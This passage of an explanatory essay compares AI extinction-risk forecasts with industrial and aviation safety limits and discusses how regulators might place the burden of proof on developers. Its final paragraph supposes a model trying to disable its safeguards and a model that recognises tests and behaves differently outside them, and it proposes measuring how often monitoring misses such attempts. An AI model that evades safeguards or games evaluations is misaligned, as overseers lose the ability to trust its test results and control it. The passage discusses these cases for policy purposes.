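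A company that sets a capability threshold must still decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a model can help to make a weapon and its safeguards block 99% of harmful requests. Whether 99% is enough depends on how many people will try, how much damage one success would do and how much risk the public should bear. A company that calls its safeguards "sufficient" has decided how much risk the public should bear without disclosing the amount.

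The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers who sign it to explain how they decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable and to justify their criteria. They must define measurable tiers of risk, mainly by capability, and allow a margin for error. They must not release a model unless they can show that its risks are acceptable. They may use probabilities but don't have to, and the code suggests no maximum, so in effect each company sets its own limit and the regulator checks its reasoning.

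### A few percent beside the industrial limits

The tournament experts' estimate of a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 works out to about 1 in 2,400 a year if the risk is spread evenly. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% works out to about 1 in 19,000 a year.

| Limit | Experts' forecast as a multiple of it | Superforecasters' forecast as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| British workers, 1 in 1,000 a year | 0.4 | 0.05 |
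| British public, 1 in 10,000 a year | 4 | 0.5 |
| Dutch floods, 1 in 100,000 a year | 41 | 5 |
| Aircraft system failure, 1 in 1 billion an hour | 47 | 6 |
| "Broadly acceptable" in Britain, 1 in 1,000,000 a year | 410 | 51 |

If the experts' figure is right, AI would be an intolerable risk to the British public, and HSE's approach would require action almost regardless of cost. If the superforecasters' figure is right, the risk would be tolerable, but only if developers had taken every precaution whose cost was not grossly out of proportion to the reduction in risk. Both forecasts are far above the level at which an operator can stop looking for improvements. The experts' figure is within the higher limit for workers, but workers choose their jobs and are paid for them.

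These comparisons treat extinction only as each person's separate risk of dying. Extending the British line for large accidents to the deaths of all 68 million people in the country gives a limit of 1 in 6.8 billion a year, and the experts' forecast is about 2.8 million times higher. That limit can't be taken literally, because ten-kilometre asteroids hit the Earth about once in 100 million years, a risk that already exceeds it, and because HSE chose the single point the line is based on with industrial accidents in mind. But a regulator would still have to explain being more lenient about extinction than about the death of one bystander.

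### Missing failure rates and the burden of proof

One objection to setting such limits for AI is that industrial limits rest on measured failure rates. Engineers know how often valves stick and pumps stop, and can combine those rates to estimate how often a reactor core will melt. Nobody has such data for the loss of control of an advanced AI system. Saeri and colleagues warn that the probabilities in their survey summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. They add that small changes in their definition of catastrophe could move a risk across the 10% line. Using such a figure to decide whether a company may operate would treat it as more precise than it is.

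The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. Five commercial power reactors have melted down, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the American target, though the target did not apply to most of those reactors and three of the meltdowns had the same cause. Aviation regulators don't ask for a failure rate for software, because software doesn't wear out like a mechanical part. Instead, they require stricter design, review and testing for any software that could bring down the aircraft. AI regulators could set similar requirements without waiting for a reliable estimate of the probability of extinction.

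Supporters of strict limits argue that if nobody can measure the risk, the developer has not shown that it is tolerable. British safety law already works roughly like this. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) expects the operator of a hazardous site to answer two questions, "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The operator must adopt any measure that looks reasonable unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. An operator who said that the chance of an explosion was unknowable would not get permission to carry on as before.

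Applied without exception, this reply would forbid almost any new technology, because a technology has no failure rates until it has been used. It also assumes that waiting is safe, which people who fear losing the race to China deny. The burden of proof is easier to defend when the developer has to prove something narrower than the absence of any risk of extinction. For instance, a company might have to show that its monitoring misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts by a model to disable its safeguards. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 test attempts without a miss, which is feasible for software but would not be for reactor accidents. The tests would have to resemble real use, and a model that could recognise a test might behave differently outside it. But the company would have to provide evidence that this was not happening, and an unconvinced regulator could refuse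 permission without proving that a catastrophe was likely.
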